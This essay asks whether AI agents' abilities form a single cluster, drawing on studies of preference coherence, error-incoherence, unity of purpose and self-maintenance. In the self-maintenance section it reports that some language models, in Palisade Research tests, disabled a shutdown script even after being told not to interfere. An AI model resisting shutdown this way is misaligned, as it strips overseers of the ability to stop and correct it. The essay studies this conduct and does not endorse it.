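People disagree about whether AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable, and there is evidence for both answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Larger models chose more decisively and seldom showed the circular preferences that a money pump exploits, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single set of preferences therefore described larger models' choices better.

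Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what happens when models fail. They wanted to know whether a model that gets something wrong does so consistently, as it might if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They separate the two with a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. A kitchen scale that reads 550 grams every time for a 500-gram bag of flour has only bias. One that reads 450 and 550 equally often has only variance, since its average is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For a scale that reads 520 and 560 equally often, the squared bias is 1,600 and the variance is 400,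 so its error-incoherence is 0.2.

The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all from 2025. In every case, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Among answers to the same question, those that took longer than usual were also more erratic, though about as accurate on average, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer.

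On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as erratic, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that networks learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently.

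These figures are shares of the error, so they can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. Suppose that a small model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and a larger one has 2 and 4. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.67, yet the larger model is both more accurate and less erratic in absolute terms. Most of its error is variance because its bias has fallen even further. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where there was a correct answer. They say that consistent errors might come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing in training, which their experiments did not cover.

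The two studies are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues asked short questions about what a model prefers, while Hägele and colleagues looked at long attempts to get something done. Many people also have stable views about what matters but carry out complicated tasks badly. For a cluster theorist, the two results together suggest that consistent answers are weak evidence of how a model will behave over a long task, which is where agency matters most.

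### Holding one purpose

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (April 2026), gives a reason to expect trouble on long tasks. Someone at a buffet wants to eat a lot and also wants her friends to think well of her. If she weighs these goals in a fairly stable way, she will do reasonably well at both. If she holds back at one moment and gorges herself at the next, she may achieve neither, however cleverly she works out each step. Shea argues that as a system's ways of choosing become more complicated, there are more ways for one of its actions to undo another, so it has a greater need for mechanisms that keep its goals consistent.

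Shea thinks that many accounts of AI agency overlook the mechanisms that keep a system consistent. Some accounts attribute goals to a system based on patterns in its behaviour, which already requires some consistency. Others look for goals that the system represents internally, but a system could represent many goals and still constantly work against itself. Shea proposes that accounts of the second kind should treat the quality of these mechanisms as a further dimension of agency. He argues for this without measuring AI systems, but experiments by Hägele and colleagues give some idea of what a lack of such mechanisms would look like.

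They also tried combining several answers to the same question, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so ten combined answers have about a tenth of the variance of one. An agent can seldom do this when it acts, because it can't average an email it has already sent with others it might have sent. Larger reasoning budgets also made most models slightly more consistent, perhaps because the models had more chances to notice mistakes and go back.

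These remedies come from engineers, whereas an animal's consistency comes partly from its body. A jay has one pair of wings and can't fly to two places at once, and its hunger determines how important eating is relative to everything else. Most AI agents have no equivalent, though the user's instructions partly serve this purpose. A useful experiment would give an agent two lasting goals that conflict, such as finishing a project soon and spending little money, and record how much it will spend to save a day at the start, middle and end. If the amount stays about the same, the agent has the sort of unity that Shea describes. If the amount keeps changing, then even a successful project would leave doubt about whether a single agent had pursued it throughout.

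### Self-maintenance

AI agents have shown little sign of self-maintenance. When METR tests an agent, the equipment that runs the tasks often breaks down, and people restart it. Chai and Railton leave self-maintenance out of their list of seven capacities, which are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a very modest sort of agent.

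The closest thing to an exception is how some models respond to shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, reported that some language models disabled a script that would have switched off their computer before they finished a set of simple problems, sometimes even after being told not to interfere. The models may only have been trying to finish the problems, though their behavior looks like self-preservation. A jay, by contrast, keeps eating whether or not it has a task to do. If a model resists shutdown only while it has unfinished work, then staying switched on is a means to finishing that work, not a goal that holds the rest of the cluster together.

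AI agents also monitor the training of other AI models, and OpenAI's agents are better at this than at most other tasks. An agent that monitors a training run helps produce a different model, on machines that people own and for reasons that people chose. A bacterium's reactions, by contrast, rebuild the same bacterium, which is a reason to doubt that this monitoring is the start of a system that reproduces itself.

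### Whether the properties rise and fall together

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has risen along with their scores on many other tests over the past few years. This is weaker evidence for a cluster than it may seem, because developers have also been making models larger and training them longer. Children's shoe size and vocabulary also grow together, because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the two are almost unrelated. The fair comparison for AI agents is between systems of similar size and date, and that evidence mostly shows uneven abilities. One company's agents succeed at 79% of one sort of research task and 25% of another, and the models METR has tested can write long programs but cannot design a test that METR would use.

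An even better test would be to change one property and see whether the others change. Reynolds suggests damaging or improving one ability at a time, which resembles how neuroscientists learned from patients like Molaison. Researchers might take away an agent's notes and measure its time horizon again, or improve its long-term memory and see whether it plans better. If losing one ability did not affect the others, they would look like separate products that companies sell together. If the others got worse in an orderly way, a shared mechanism would be more likely. These results would distinguish the two sides better than another year of rising averages, which both sides expect.

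Chai and Railton think their seven capacities form a connected functional kind, because together the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. They also suggest that systems may form several clusters corresponding to different types of agent. This may be right for AI agents, whose abilities group differently from an animal's. The table gives the current status of five generalisations about organisms that plan.

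| What holds for organisms that plan | Does it hold for AI agents? | What would count against that verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They have an internal model of their surroundings | Probably | Agents finish long tasks in an unfamiliar setting, although their choices between goals there imply a badly mistaken model |
| They go on learning as they act | Only through notes and the text so far | Agents with fixed parameters and no notes turn out to improve steadily from one session to the next |
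| They maintain themselves | No | Agents regularly secure their own upkeep when no task calls for it |
| They can turn their abilities to many new problems | In part | Agents do as well at judgement and unfamiliar work as at coding, or a slight rewording of coding tasks defeats them |
| They weigh their goals in a fairly stable way | Unclear | Either a steady or a wandering rate of exchange between two conflicting goals would settle it |

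Biology left open whether a planner needs something at stake, and the finding on self-maintenance bears on that question. An AI agent that spends the equivalent of a working day on a faulty program, changing its approach as it goes, seems to plan without maintaining itself, which is the case biology lacked. If so, self-maintenance should drop out of the narrower cluster under Buckner's procedure.

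Those who think a planner needs something at stake can reasonably reply that language models learned from the writing of living people, so perhaps they borrow the results of planning by beings that had needs. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, partly answers this. As Chai and Railton describe, it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and came up with moves that no expert had considered. It looks ahead, it learned how to evaluate the positions it finds, and it has never had to keep itself going. But it plans only within its games. If a system learned without human examples and could plan its way through many unfamiliar kinds of task, it would be much harder to explain its planning as borrowed from living beings.
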